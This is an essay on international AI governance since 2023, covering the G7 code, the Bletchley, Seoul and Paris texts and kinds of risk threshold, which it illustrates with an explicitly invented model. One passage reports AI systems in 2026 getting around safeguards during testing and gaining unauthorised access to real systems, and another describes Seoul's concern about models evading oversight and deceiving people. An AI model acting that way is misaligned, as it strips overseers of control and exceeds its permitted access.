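# The G7 AI code, the Bletchley summit and the search for shared risk thresholds for frontier AI

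## The G7 code of conduct, the Bletchley summit and what a risk threshold is

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Two lines of diplomacy about its risks began in 2023. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process and published its founding text, a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers (the G7 code), on 30 October. The United Kingdom opened a series of summits at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed the series' founding text, the Bletchley Declaration, on 1 November.

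Neither text contains a threshold, meaning a stated point at which a risk becomes too great or extra precautions are required. Governments first promised to identify thresholds in May 2024, when 27 states and the EU agreed in Seoul to do so for severe risks from frontier AI (the Seoul pledge). People disagree about whether declarations like these can lead to common risk definitions, thresholds and milestones. Much of the disagreement is about politics or measurement, but some arises because "threshold" has several quite different meanings.

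### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU also takes part, and *Shaping Global AI Governance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it a "nonenumerated member". Statements by G7 leaders carry political weight but create no legal duties. Japan held the rotating presidency in 2023, and the leaders met in Hiroshima that May, half a year after the release of ChatGPT.

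In their communiqué of 20 May, reprinted by Japan's Cabinet Office in *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), the leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. The group was to hold its discussions by the end of the year, with help from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that does policy research. The leaders suggested copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as topics. Their list did not include weapons or loss of control, which is when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The leaders also noted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members", a reservation that recurs in most of the later texts.

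Over the summer the OECD drew up a report from members' contributions. Their concerns were still mostly familiar ones, such as disinformation, privacy, intellectual property, fairness, safety and security. But in a statement on 7 September 2023, the G7 digital ministers called a code for developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" and set out ten draft principles for "advanced AI systems", the G7's term for much the same thing as frontier AI. In October Japan's prime minister, Kishida Fumio, gave the timetable in a speech that the Prime Minister's Office of Japan published as *Internet Governance Forum 2023* (2023). The principles and code for developers were to be ready for an online meeting of G7 leaders that autumn, and principles for everyone else by the end of the year.

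The leaders kept to it in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), dated 30 October, where they welcomed both documents and called on developers to commit to the code.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* consists of eleven actions. Developers should look for risks and reduce them at every stage, using outside testers as well as their own. They should watch for misuse after release, publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and disclose their risk management policies. They should guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and label AI-generated content where technically feasible. The remaining actions concern safety research, work on problems such as climate and health, technical standards,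 and the handling of personal data and copyrighted material. The G7 added the item on data and copyright to the ten actions from September.

Some of the vagueness is deliberate. In its account of the process, the Government of Japan explains that the drafters kept "a certain level of abstraction" so that people with different perspectives could agree on the wording. Matsuo Yutaka, the chair of Japan's AI Strategy Council, thought it "a great achievement" that the drafters included as much detail as they did.

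The G7 digital ministers completed the package in their statement of 1 December 2023. The statement contains a Comprehensive Policy Framework that combines the OECD's report, the principles, the code and some joint projects. It also adds a twelfth principle on digital literacy and responsible use. The ministers promised to propose monitoring tools that would hold developers to the code, which later led to the reporting framework, a voluntary OECD questionnaire.

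### The summit at Bletchley Park

The British government wanted a narrower conversation. Its scope paper for the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, the government's discussion paper for participants, gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as current examples.

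This definition is relative. It covers whichever models are most advanced at the time, so a model drops out of the category once better ones appear, even though it can still do everything it could before. The law firm Bristows, in *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, traced much of the summit's focus to a July 2023 paper by researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and other organisations. That earlier paper used the term for foundation models (general models that others can adapt to many uses) that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its definition implies a rough threshold, because somebody has to decide what counts as sufficient. The summit's definition required no such decision, which probably made it easier for 28 countries to accept, but accepting it did not settle when a model becomes dangerous.

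Within frontier AI, the scope paper prioritised misuse, for example by people planning biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing international processes and national policy. Weeks before the summit, Infosecurity Magazine reported calls to widen the agenda in *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

About 150 people attended the Bletchley summit. On the first day they split into roundtables, which the UK Government summarised in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the one on unpredictable leaps in capability. In the roundtable on loss of control, participants thought that current systems were fairly easy to control, but that nobody had enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future ones. According to the summary, greater restrictions on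 some frontier development, or even a pause, "may be suitable".

The UK Government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that day. In it, the signatories accept that the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. Their agenda is to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them, and to develop their own risk-based policies in response, working together "as appropriate".

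On the second day, governments backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). A smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should take part in testing new models before and after release, and the UK launched its AI Safety Institute to do such testing.

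### Two texts compared

Every G7 member and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did 21 other countries, including China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria. CSIS counts the G7's smaller membership as a strength, because most companies that develop advanced AI are based in G7 countries, and governments that share democratic commitments can write about rights as well as safety. But no G7 text can bring in China, and the G7 ministers had in any case spoken of cooperation with "like-minded partners".

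China signed the Bletchley Declaration but is not listed in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from the second day's session. That statement lists ten countries and the EU, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. No Chinese company is listed either, although Alibaba and Tencent were at the summit, according to the list of participants in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023). Almost three times as many countries agreed on a description of the risks as agreed on a plan for testing. The smaller group also put off setting shared standards, which its governments would "develop in due course".

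The two texts also have different audiences. The G7 addressed its code to organisations that build AI, in companies, universities, civil society or government, and nearly all its provisions are worded as things they "should" do. The only notable task the G7 governments gave themselves in it was to develop monitoring tools. The Bletchley declaration is mainly about what states would do. Its signatories said frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring dangerous capabilities, but asked them for nothing more definite. So even if a developer followed the whole code and every signatory honoured the declaration, nobody would have a duty to stop a particular model.

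On the risks themselves the code is the more concrete document. The G7 listed the following for developers' attention:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, especially lower barriers for non-state actors
- offensive cyber capabilities
- threats to health and safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
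- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- chain reactions from a single event, with effects on "up to an entire city"

The Bletchley signatories singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation among frontier risks, but did not mention chemical or nuclear weapons. They went further than the G7 on loss of control, referring generally to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", while the G7 code covers only self-replication and the training of other models. The two lists still overlap heavily on biology, cyber attacks and disinformation, so disagreement over which dangers to include is not what has delayed common thresholds since.

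The G7 promised to review the code as the technology changed, to develop the monitoring tools, and to keep a public list of organisations that had committed to it. The Bletchley signatories agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to hold the next full summit a year after Bletchley.

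Neither text sets a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. The closest the code comes is a sentence in which the G7 says it is "not acceptable" to develop or deploy AI in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". This has the form of a risk threshold, since it separates what is acceptable from what is not, but the G7 did not define "substantial". Nor did it define "unreasonable" in the passage on testing, where it asks developers to make sure that their systems pose no unreasonable risks. It also did not say who would judge whether a risk was substantial or unreasonable. As soon as the documents came out, the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells pointed out in *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence* that the G7 wanted measures "commensurate to the risks" but gave no method for assessing risks or sorting them into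 tiers.

The Bletchley signatories were more open about not setting a common threshold. They wrote that countries might classify risks "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". This left countries free to classify risks differently, although a common threshold would have to start from a common classification.

Risk thresholds were discussed at the summit, but the declaration did not mention them. A few days earlier, the UK Government had published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a set of suggested practices for companies that included fixing risk thresholds in advance. "Defining risk thresholds" was also on the agenda of the roundtable that Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, chaired. The published summary of that discussion contains no figure or candidate threshold, but it includes the view that company policies "don't replace the need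 for governments to set standards and regulate". The chair's summary of the whole summit goes a little further, in a list of "more ambitious policies" for later meetings. One suggestion was that models that met certain capability thresholds might have to pass through "gates", with developers proving them safe before release. Another was that governments could set standards for how often a system may fail, measured in a reproducible way. By the end of 2023, governments had discussed thresholds but had left them to companies for the time being and to future summits after that.

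### How the two processes fitted together

The officials working on the G7 code and the British summit knew each other's work well, and many worked on both. The G7 leaders ended their October statement by looking forward to the summit. In its scope paper, the UK had said that the summit was building on the Hiroshima AI Process and other efforts, and should complement them. Kishida joined by video and, as The Japan Times (2023) reported, referred to the G7 statement and announced the plan to finish the policy framework by the end of the year. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications described this as part of Japan's outreach in *「広島ＡＩプロセスに関するＧ７首脳声明」の発出* (2023), a note on the leaders' statement. Komori Takuo, a parliamentary vice-minister, held talks on the margins of the summit with British, Italian, American and Australian counterparts, including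 on how to proceed with the Hiroshima process.

In return, the chair's summary of the summit mentioned the G7's work favourably, recording that participants expected the principles and code to "establish a baseline for developers at the forefront of AI". Half a year later, Kishida similarly told the Seoul summit, in a message from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, that the two initiatives were "complementary to one another". The two processes were only loosely linked, however. Neither needed the other's results, and nobody proposed using the baseline from one to set the testing standards of the other.

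Writing just before the summit opened, Sanchez-Graells asked what it could add. He argued that the G7 had already covered the most advanced systems, and that since its members had evidently not been ready to go into more detail, it seemed "hard to fathom" that they would be ready two days later. He also found it striking that the EU and the UK had both endorsed the same principles. The EU was finishing its AI Act, a binding law that sorts AI systems by risk, while the UK's March 2023 white paper set out a "pro-innovation" approach built on five broad principles such as safety, fairness and accountability. Sanchez-Graells regarded the UK approach as entirely deregulatory. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had also rejected a "rush to regulate" as a "point of principle", in a speech that the law firm Allen & Overy discussed in *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*.

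Sanchez-Graells reasoned that if governments with such different plans could sign the same text, it must leave them a great deal of room, since regulatory approaches diverge only once principles become specific. This is a good argument, and the Japanese government's own remark about abstraction supports it. The agreement of October 2023 is therefore weak evidence that G7 members would accept the same threshold, because they had not yet had to agree on anything that specific. His forecast for the summit was less accurate, although he was right about the detail of the declaration. He expected China's part to be unclear and perhaps marginal, but China signed. He was not hoping for much progress, but the summit produced a scientific report and a testing plan.

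### Five kinds of line

Company policies, laws and summit texts now use the words "threshold" and "red line" with different meanings. The differences are easiest to see with an example, here an imaginary model called Kestrel, whose figures are all invented.

A **compute threshold** is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps), above which legal duties apply. Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Kestrel's developer used 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so Kestrel falls below it. A compute threshold is useful because a developer can work out the figure before the model exists, but compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends it as a first filter to pick out models that need a closer look, because better data, better optimisation and new designs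 can all make a model more capable without more computation. Kestrel's developer had very good data, and Kestrel performs like a model well above the threshold.

A **capability threshold** is something a model can do that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes it as the point where a specific capability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. For example, one way a model can reach OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk is by automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". Kestrel crosses this threshold when its testers give it a reasonably well-defended practice network and it breaks in and takes control without help.

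How much harm will follow is a separate matter, and that is the subject of a **risk threshold**: a level of expected harm, taking likelihood and severity together, above which a risk is unacceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the general form. The likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. One can also state the threshold as an amount of expected harm per year. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate that amount for each type of attack by multiplying three numbers:

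$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

Here *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the average harm from a success. The risk attributed to the model is the difference between this figure with AI and without it.

Suppose that without Kestrel, criminals attempt a certain kind of crime 10,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. Expected harm is $400 million a year. With Kestrel available through a public API (users send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the model itself), attempts rise to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%. Expected harm is now $720 million a year, so Kestrel has added $320 million. If the risk threshold is an extra $500 million a year, Kestrel is below it, even though it has crossed the capability threshold.

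Suppose the developer publishes the weights instead, so that anyone can download Kestrel, copy it and remove its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues account for this with a multiplier, which they set at 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for open weights. If the multiplier for Kestrel is 2, the added harm becomes $640 million, which puts the model over the risk threshold even though its abilities have not changed.

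A **harm definition** is a legal description of the outcome to be prevented. Laws in California and New York set it at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI sets "severe harm" far higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the sentence from Koessler and colleagues, a harm definition supplies X, the bad event, but not Y, the probability of that event that is too high. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores company policies, gives OpenAI only partial credit for its definition because OpenAI had not explicitly connected it to the capability thresholds that determine what the company does.

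Kestrel shows why the harm definition and the risk threshold must not be confused. Its extra harm comes from 160 more successful attacks a year at $2 million each. No single attack comes close to $1 billion, so none meets the harm definition, even with open weights, when total expected harm exceeds the risk threshold. Conversely, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a single $10 billion disaster adds only $10 million a year in expected harm. That is well below Kestrel's risk threshold, but the disaster would cause ten times the harm needed to meet the harm definition.

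Finally, a **shared milestone** is either a date by which states promise to take a joint step or a capability that triggers one. The 2023 texts contain milestones set by date, such as the G7's framework by the end of the year and the next summit in 2024, but none that depend on what AI can do. If states had agreed to meet within 60 days of any model breaking into the practice network unaided, they would now have to meet about Kestrel, whatever its developer decides about release.

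| Line (all invented) | Kestrel through a public API | Kestrel with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold: 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Capability threshold: breaks into a defended network unaided | Crossed | Crossed |
| Risk threshold: $500 million of added expected harm a year | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Harm definition: one event with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Not met | Not met |
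| Shared milestone: states meet once a model passes the network test | Triggered | Triggered |

Companies already differ in this way. When Anterola and colleagues compared policies in July 2026, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depended on "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's depended on what the model could do. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic had dropped its cyber category but continued to test for the capability. Three developers that had all promised to set thresholds could reach three different conclusions about the same model while following their own rules.

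Koessler and colleagues propose using the kinds of threshold together, by first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then working backwards to the capabilities that would produce it and testing for those. Working backwards requires a model of how a capability turns into harm, like the multiplication above but with real numbers. Several experts who discussed the problem around the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris identified this step as a difficulty. According to the OECD's account, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, uncertainty about risk modelling had already led developers to set their thresholds in different ways.

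## The case that declarations can build up to shared thresholds

One response to the vagueness of the 2023 texts is that agreements often start vague and become more precise later. For AI thresholds, this argument has four premises. Declarations give governments a common vocabulary. As governments use it, they narrow a long list of worries to a few named risks. Once a risk is named and described, experts can set a threshold for it. Each summit makes it more embarrassing for a government to abandon what it signed at the last one.

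Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, came close to making this argument when the Seoul summit ended in May 2024. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, she spoke of a "Bletchley Effect" and said "Phase Two" of the safety agenda was beginning. Companies would set risk thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

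On this view, it doesn't matter much that any one declaration lacks a threshold, as long as successive declarations get closer to setting one. Anyone can check whether they do, because governments publish the texts.

### A shared vocabulary

Governments discussed thresholds at Bletchley but left them out of their declaration. Six months later, on 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which addressed thresholds and contains the Seoul pledge. They acknowledged a role in identifying thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI "would be severe without appropriate mitigations", a kind of risk threshold. They also planned to set capability thresholds by defining the model capabilities that could pose such risks. They aimed to develop proposals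 for consideration before the AI Action Summit in France, which took place in February 2025 and produced no agreed threshold.

The phrase "without appropriate mitigations" means judging a model as if it had no safeguards. Suppose that Kestrel, the imaginary model from the earlier example, comes with filters that block nearly every criminal request. Kestrel could still be over a threshold of the Seoul kind, because the assessor has to ignore the filters. Crossing the threshold would show that Kestrel needs good safeguards, but not whether the risk is acceptable once it has them. A risk threshold in the usual sense settles that question too. The Seoul version commits a government to less, which presumably made it easier for 27 countries to sign.

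The ministers also listed what an assessment of risk might take into account:

- the model's capabilities, limitations and propensities (what it tends to do, as distinct from what it can do)
- the safeguards in place, and how well they stand up to attacks and manipulation
- foreseeable uses and misuses
- the context of deployment, including any larger system around the model
- the model's reach
- "other relevant risk factors"

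The criteria include safeguards, although the threshold ignores them. The threshold seems meant to identify the models that need safeguards, and the criteria to help people judge how much risk remains once those are in place. The ministers did not say this explicitly, and they gave no weights or figures for any of the criteria, but they offered more guidance than the G7 had in 2023.

The British government announced that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". That goes slightly further than what the ministers wrote, because they did not describe the thresholds as shared or common. A group of countries could identify thresholds together, consider the proposals and then each adopt a different one.

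### A shorter list of risks

The G7 code lists seven kinds of risk, from biological weapons to bias and threats to democratic values. In Seoul the ministers still wanted to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", but they gave only two examples of severe ones. The first was that a model might meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. The second was that a model might evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission.

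The Seoul examples did not include cyber attacks, which the Bletchley signatories had singled out. Nine heads of state or government and nine companies included them in a joint text signed in Paris on 9 November 2026. The French president's office, the Élysée, published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Paris signatories promised to focus particularly on dangerous misuse, "including in the cyber and CBRN domains", and on risks from growing autonomy or from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend), including loss of control.

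So the list of risks shrank from seven to three. Disinformation, bias and privacy dropped out, and the three that remain are roughly the ones for which leading developers have written their own capability thresholds. This comparison makes the second premise look a little stronger than it is, because the G7 wanted its code to cover nearly everything, whereas the Paris meeting was about safety and security from the start. Cyber risk also disappeared from the list for a while. Still, meetings with different hosts and guests kept returning to the same few dangers, which is about what we would expect if the premise were true.

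### From a named risk to a threshold

The argument depends most on the third premise, and biological weapons are a good test of it. To turn the worry about AI helping with such weapons into a capability threshold, somebody has to decide who is getting the help, what task they are attempting, what to compare the result with and how much help is too much. At Bletchley, governments named biotechnology as an area of concern but decided none of these things. In Seoul they settled who (non-state actors) and partly settled the task (developing, producing, acquiring or using a weapon), but they used the word "meaningfully" instead of specifying how much help is too much.

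In an invented example of a more complete threshold, untrained volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. With only a search engine, 5% succeed. A model crosses the threshold if at least 15% succeed with its help. This adds a test, a baseline and a figure to the Seoul wording. Supporters of the step-by-step approach think later meetings can agree on all three, and for biology at least, that seems possible.

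Loss of control is harder to describe in advance, but in 2026 governments had real events to describe. That summer, capable AI systems got around safeguards during testing, exploited security vulnerabilities and gained access to real-world systems without authorisation. People inside the companies also issued public warnings. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) mentions one by Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic. The warnings prompted Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, to start calling leaders abroad. He said that if the heads of three arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in.

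On 21 September 2026 Støre and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), backed by leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

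That last clause describes a shared milestone based on what AI can do, whereas the 2023 texts set only dates. Stubb repeated the idea in the press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). He also said there that countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice.

The leaders didn't name a capability or a level, and "explore creating" is a cautious phrase. But they attached a consequence to crossing a threshold, which the Seoul ministers had not done. For the third premise, this is real progress on what a threshold would be for, but the question of where to set it is as open as it was in 2024.

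In 2024 the Seoul ministers had, in a way, anticipated the incidents of summer 2026. They wrote that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", and gave getting around safeguards as an example. This is good evidence that the vocabulary was useful, because it identified a real danger before there was much sign of it. The incidents are also evidence that shared vocabulary was not enough, since no threshold obliged governments to meet when they happened and a prime minister had to make a phone call instead.

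### The cost of going back

Diplomats like to cite earlier texts, and the habit gives some support to the fourth premise. The Seoul ministers opened by acknowledging what governments had begun at Bletchley. The signatories of the Paris Declaration went further and named five efforts that had "laid the groundwork" for theirs:

- the Hiroshima process
- the Frontier Safety Commitments that companies made in Seoul
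- a G7 meeting on AI in Evian
- a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026
- the Call for Control

Here governments treated the G7 process and the summit series as foundations for the same text.

Later promises built on earlier ones and were firmer. In Seoul, ministers spoke of a "plan" and an "ambition". In Paris, policy makers, researchers and developers were "committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards, tools and methods. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Developers committed to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control.

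The shutdown promise covers training and internal use, whereas in 2024 ministers had described their role as managing the risks of models that were "commercially or publicly available". The wider scope matters because a model can get around safeguards in a laboratory long before any customer uses it.

Britain wants to continue the sequence in 2027, when it presides over the G20, a much broader group of major economies than the G7. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the idea in New York in September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham thought Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker", and that he said warnings from people who know the technology had made him think again.

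On 30 November Burnham gave more detail. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) he called for urgent international agreement on four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public hear about the risks.
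3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and out of the reach of bad actors.

Under the plan, Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The leaders' summit in Manchester follows on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

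This institute is probably the best evidence for the fourth premise. Britain launched it at Bletchley as the AI Safety Institute. The country has since changed its governing party once and its prime minister twice, but the institute has survived and is now drafting standards for the G20. An organisation that has staff and a budget and regularly writes to the prime minister is harder for a government to ignore than a paragraph in a declaration.

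Some of the newer initiatives are also starting to connect. Norway, which helped launch the Call for Control, agreed with Britain on 12 November to exchange good practice on testing and evaluating AI. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers also pledged to look for ways their international initiatives could reinforce each other. The statement creates no legal obligations.

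But the Paris text also shows that a government can quietly go back on a pledge. Its signatories cited the commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul, but left out the statement that ministers agreed there the next day, which contains the Seoul pledge. Only five of the nine governments that signed in Paris had joined that pledge in their own name, so 22 of the 27 states behind it made no new promise in Paris. Seoul had a target date for proposals on thresholds, but the Paris signatories set none for their common framework. If summits do make it harder for governments to retreat, they seem to do so mainly for the countries that keep attending.

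### The word missing from the Paris Declaration

The strongest objection to this view comes from reading the texts in order. Cyber attacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control recur across them, but the word "threshold" does not appear in the Paris Declaration or on the British government's page on the Manchester Compact.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 | Plan for Manchester, November 2026 |
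|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Named | Not named | Only as recent incidents | Named | Not in the guardrails |
| CBRN weapons | Biotechnology only | Chemical and biological | Not named | Named | Not named |
| Loss of control | In general terms | Named, with specific behaviours | In general terms | Named | In general terms |
| The word "threshold" | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If all four premises were true, we would expect thresholds to become more prominent as the list of risks got shorter. In 2024, ministers planned to identify thresholds by a certain date. By September 2026, thresholds were left for a future institution to watch. Seven weeks later, they were absent from a text whose signatories cited the September appeal as one of its foundations. President Emmanuel Macron took three priorities from the Paris talks, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety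 Priorities*: independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. None of these requires anyone to decide how much risk is too much. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text lacked teeth.

Burnham's "line in the sand", that humans must always retain control of AI systems, has the same gap. Few governments would object to the principle, but to use it as a threshold, they would have to agree on how to tell when humans are losing control and how much loss of control should trigger action.

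Defenders of the declarations can reply that a common method of evaluation has to come first. The arithmetic is on their side. Suppose governments agreed that a model crosses the cyber threshold if it breaks into a defended practice network at least once during testing. A certain model succeeds in 5% of its attempts. One country's institute allows 10 attempts and another's allows 100. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

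$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n$$

which comes to about 40% for 10 attempts and over 99% for 100. The first institute will probably clear the model, and the second will almost certainly flag it. The governments share a threshold on paper and still reach opposite verdicts on the same model. They need to agree on the number of attempts, the network and the model's tools before the threshold means anything, and common methods and a standard format for results are exactly what the Paris signatories promised.

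The declaration could also lead to shared thresholds because some of its provisions cannot work without them. The signatories want rapid alert systems, and they see value in classifying incidents the same way and sharing information about "serious" ones. Someone would have to define what triggers an alert and which incidents count as serious. Officials may find it easier to agree on these definitions as technical details than as thresholds in a leaders' declaration. They would be thresholds for reporting, though, and a government could share every report promptly without ever deciding that a model was too dangerous to release.

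The reply is a good reason to develop methods early, but a weaker one for dropping the word "thresholds". In Seoul, ministers planned for their safety institutes to share evaluation datasets and work on testing guidelines while governments identified thresholds. They recognised that they needed more data on some risks, but still wanted "proactive measures". Two and a half years later, governments were still promising a common method, but the text no longer mentioned the thresholds that were supposed to develop alongside it.

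A shared testing method also doesn't settle where the threshold should be. Once both institutes run the same test and find that the model succeeds one time in twenty, their governments still have to decide whether that is too often. More testing will make the figure more precise but won't make the decision easier. Nothing signed since Bletchley shows governments making this decision together, so the belief that they will do so once the methods are ready rests more on hope than on precedent.

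Waiting is also risky if AI improves quickly. In a letter that Burnham quoted to a parliamentary committee, the AI Security Institute wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the Manchester summit before acting, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute's *Technical primer*, on the use of AI to build better AI, warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities and assess risks, although it also gives reasons why progress might slow down. If measurement did fall behind, it would be a problem for the method-first reply, because evaluators could finish each common method just as the models outgrow it. Governments could avoid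 this by setting a provisional threshold now, with a fixed date for revising it, but neither the leaders behind the Call for Control nor the Paris signatories proposed one, and Burnham's four guardrails do not include one.

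## The case for making national assessments comparable instead

Governments may not need a common threshold. If each can read the others' risk assessments and has reason to trust them, each can apply its own threshold to the same evidence. Since 2023, Japan, the OECD and the G7's digital ministers have mostly worked towards this more modest goal of comparable assessments, though they have shown this view more through the work they have organised than through explicit argument.

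The two institutes in the earlier example tested whether the same model could break into a practice network and reached opposite verdicts. Suppose the first recorded no break-ins in 10 attempts and the second recorded five in 100. These results are consistent, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time will often fail ten times in a row. If both institutes used the same network and tools and published their counts, a third government could pool the results, get 5 successes in 110 attempts, and apply whatever limit its own law sets. Governments could then agree on how often the model succeeds and still disagree about acceptable risk. One that tolerates a 10% success rate would allow the model, and one that tolerates 1% would not.

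Comparing national assessments only works if the institutes publish counts and methods as well as verdicts, and if outsiders have some reason to believe them. The G7's reporting scheme is the obvious place to look for both.

### What developers report to the OECD

The G7 promised in 2023 to monitor how developers apply its code of conduct. In *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, published in March 2024, its ministers asked for tools to track how organisations that voluntarily commit to the code apply it. They wanted to "foster accountability" and find out whether the code was having any effect. The G7 gave the job to the OECD, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

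*Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, a 2024 CSIS paper that the Japanese government helped to fund, proposed a more ambitious plan. It called the code's eleven actions "too vague for AI developers to subscribe to or implement" without more detail. CSIS wanted the G7 to add enough detail for the EU to presume that a developer who followed the code also met the EU's own codes of practice for general-purpose models. Members of the European Parliament told CSIS that they supported the idea. This would have been a strong form of comparability, since work done to satisfy one authority would have counted with another. CSIS thought the G7 had until February 2025, when the EU needed a draft of its codes.

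What the OECD launched on 7 February 2025, as it recalls in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, was a questionnaire. The questions follow the code's eleven actions. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the areas they cover:

- how the organisation identifies risks
- information security
- transparency
- governance
- content authentication, such as labels on AI-generated images
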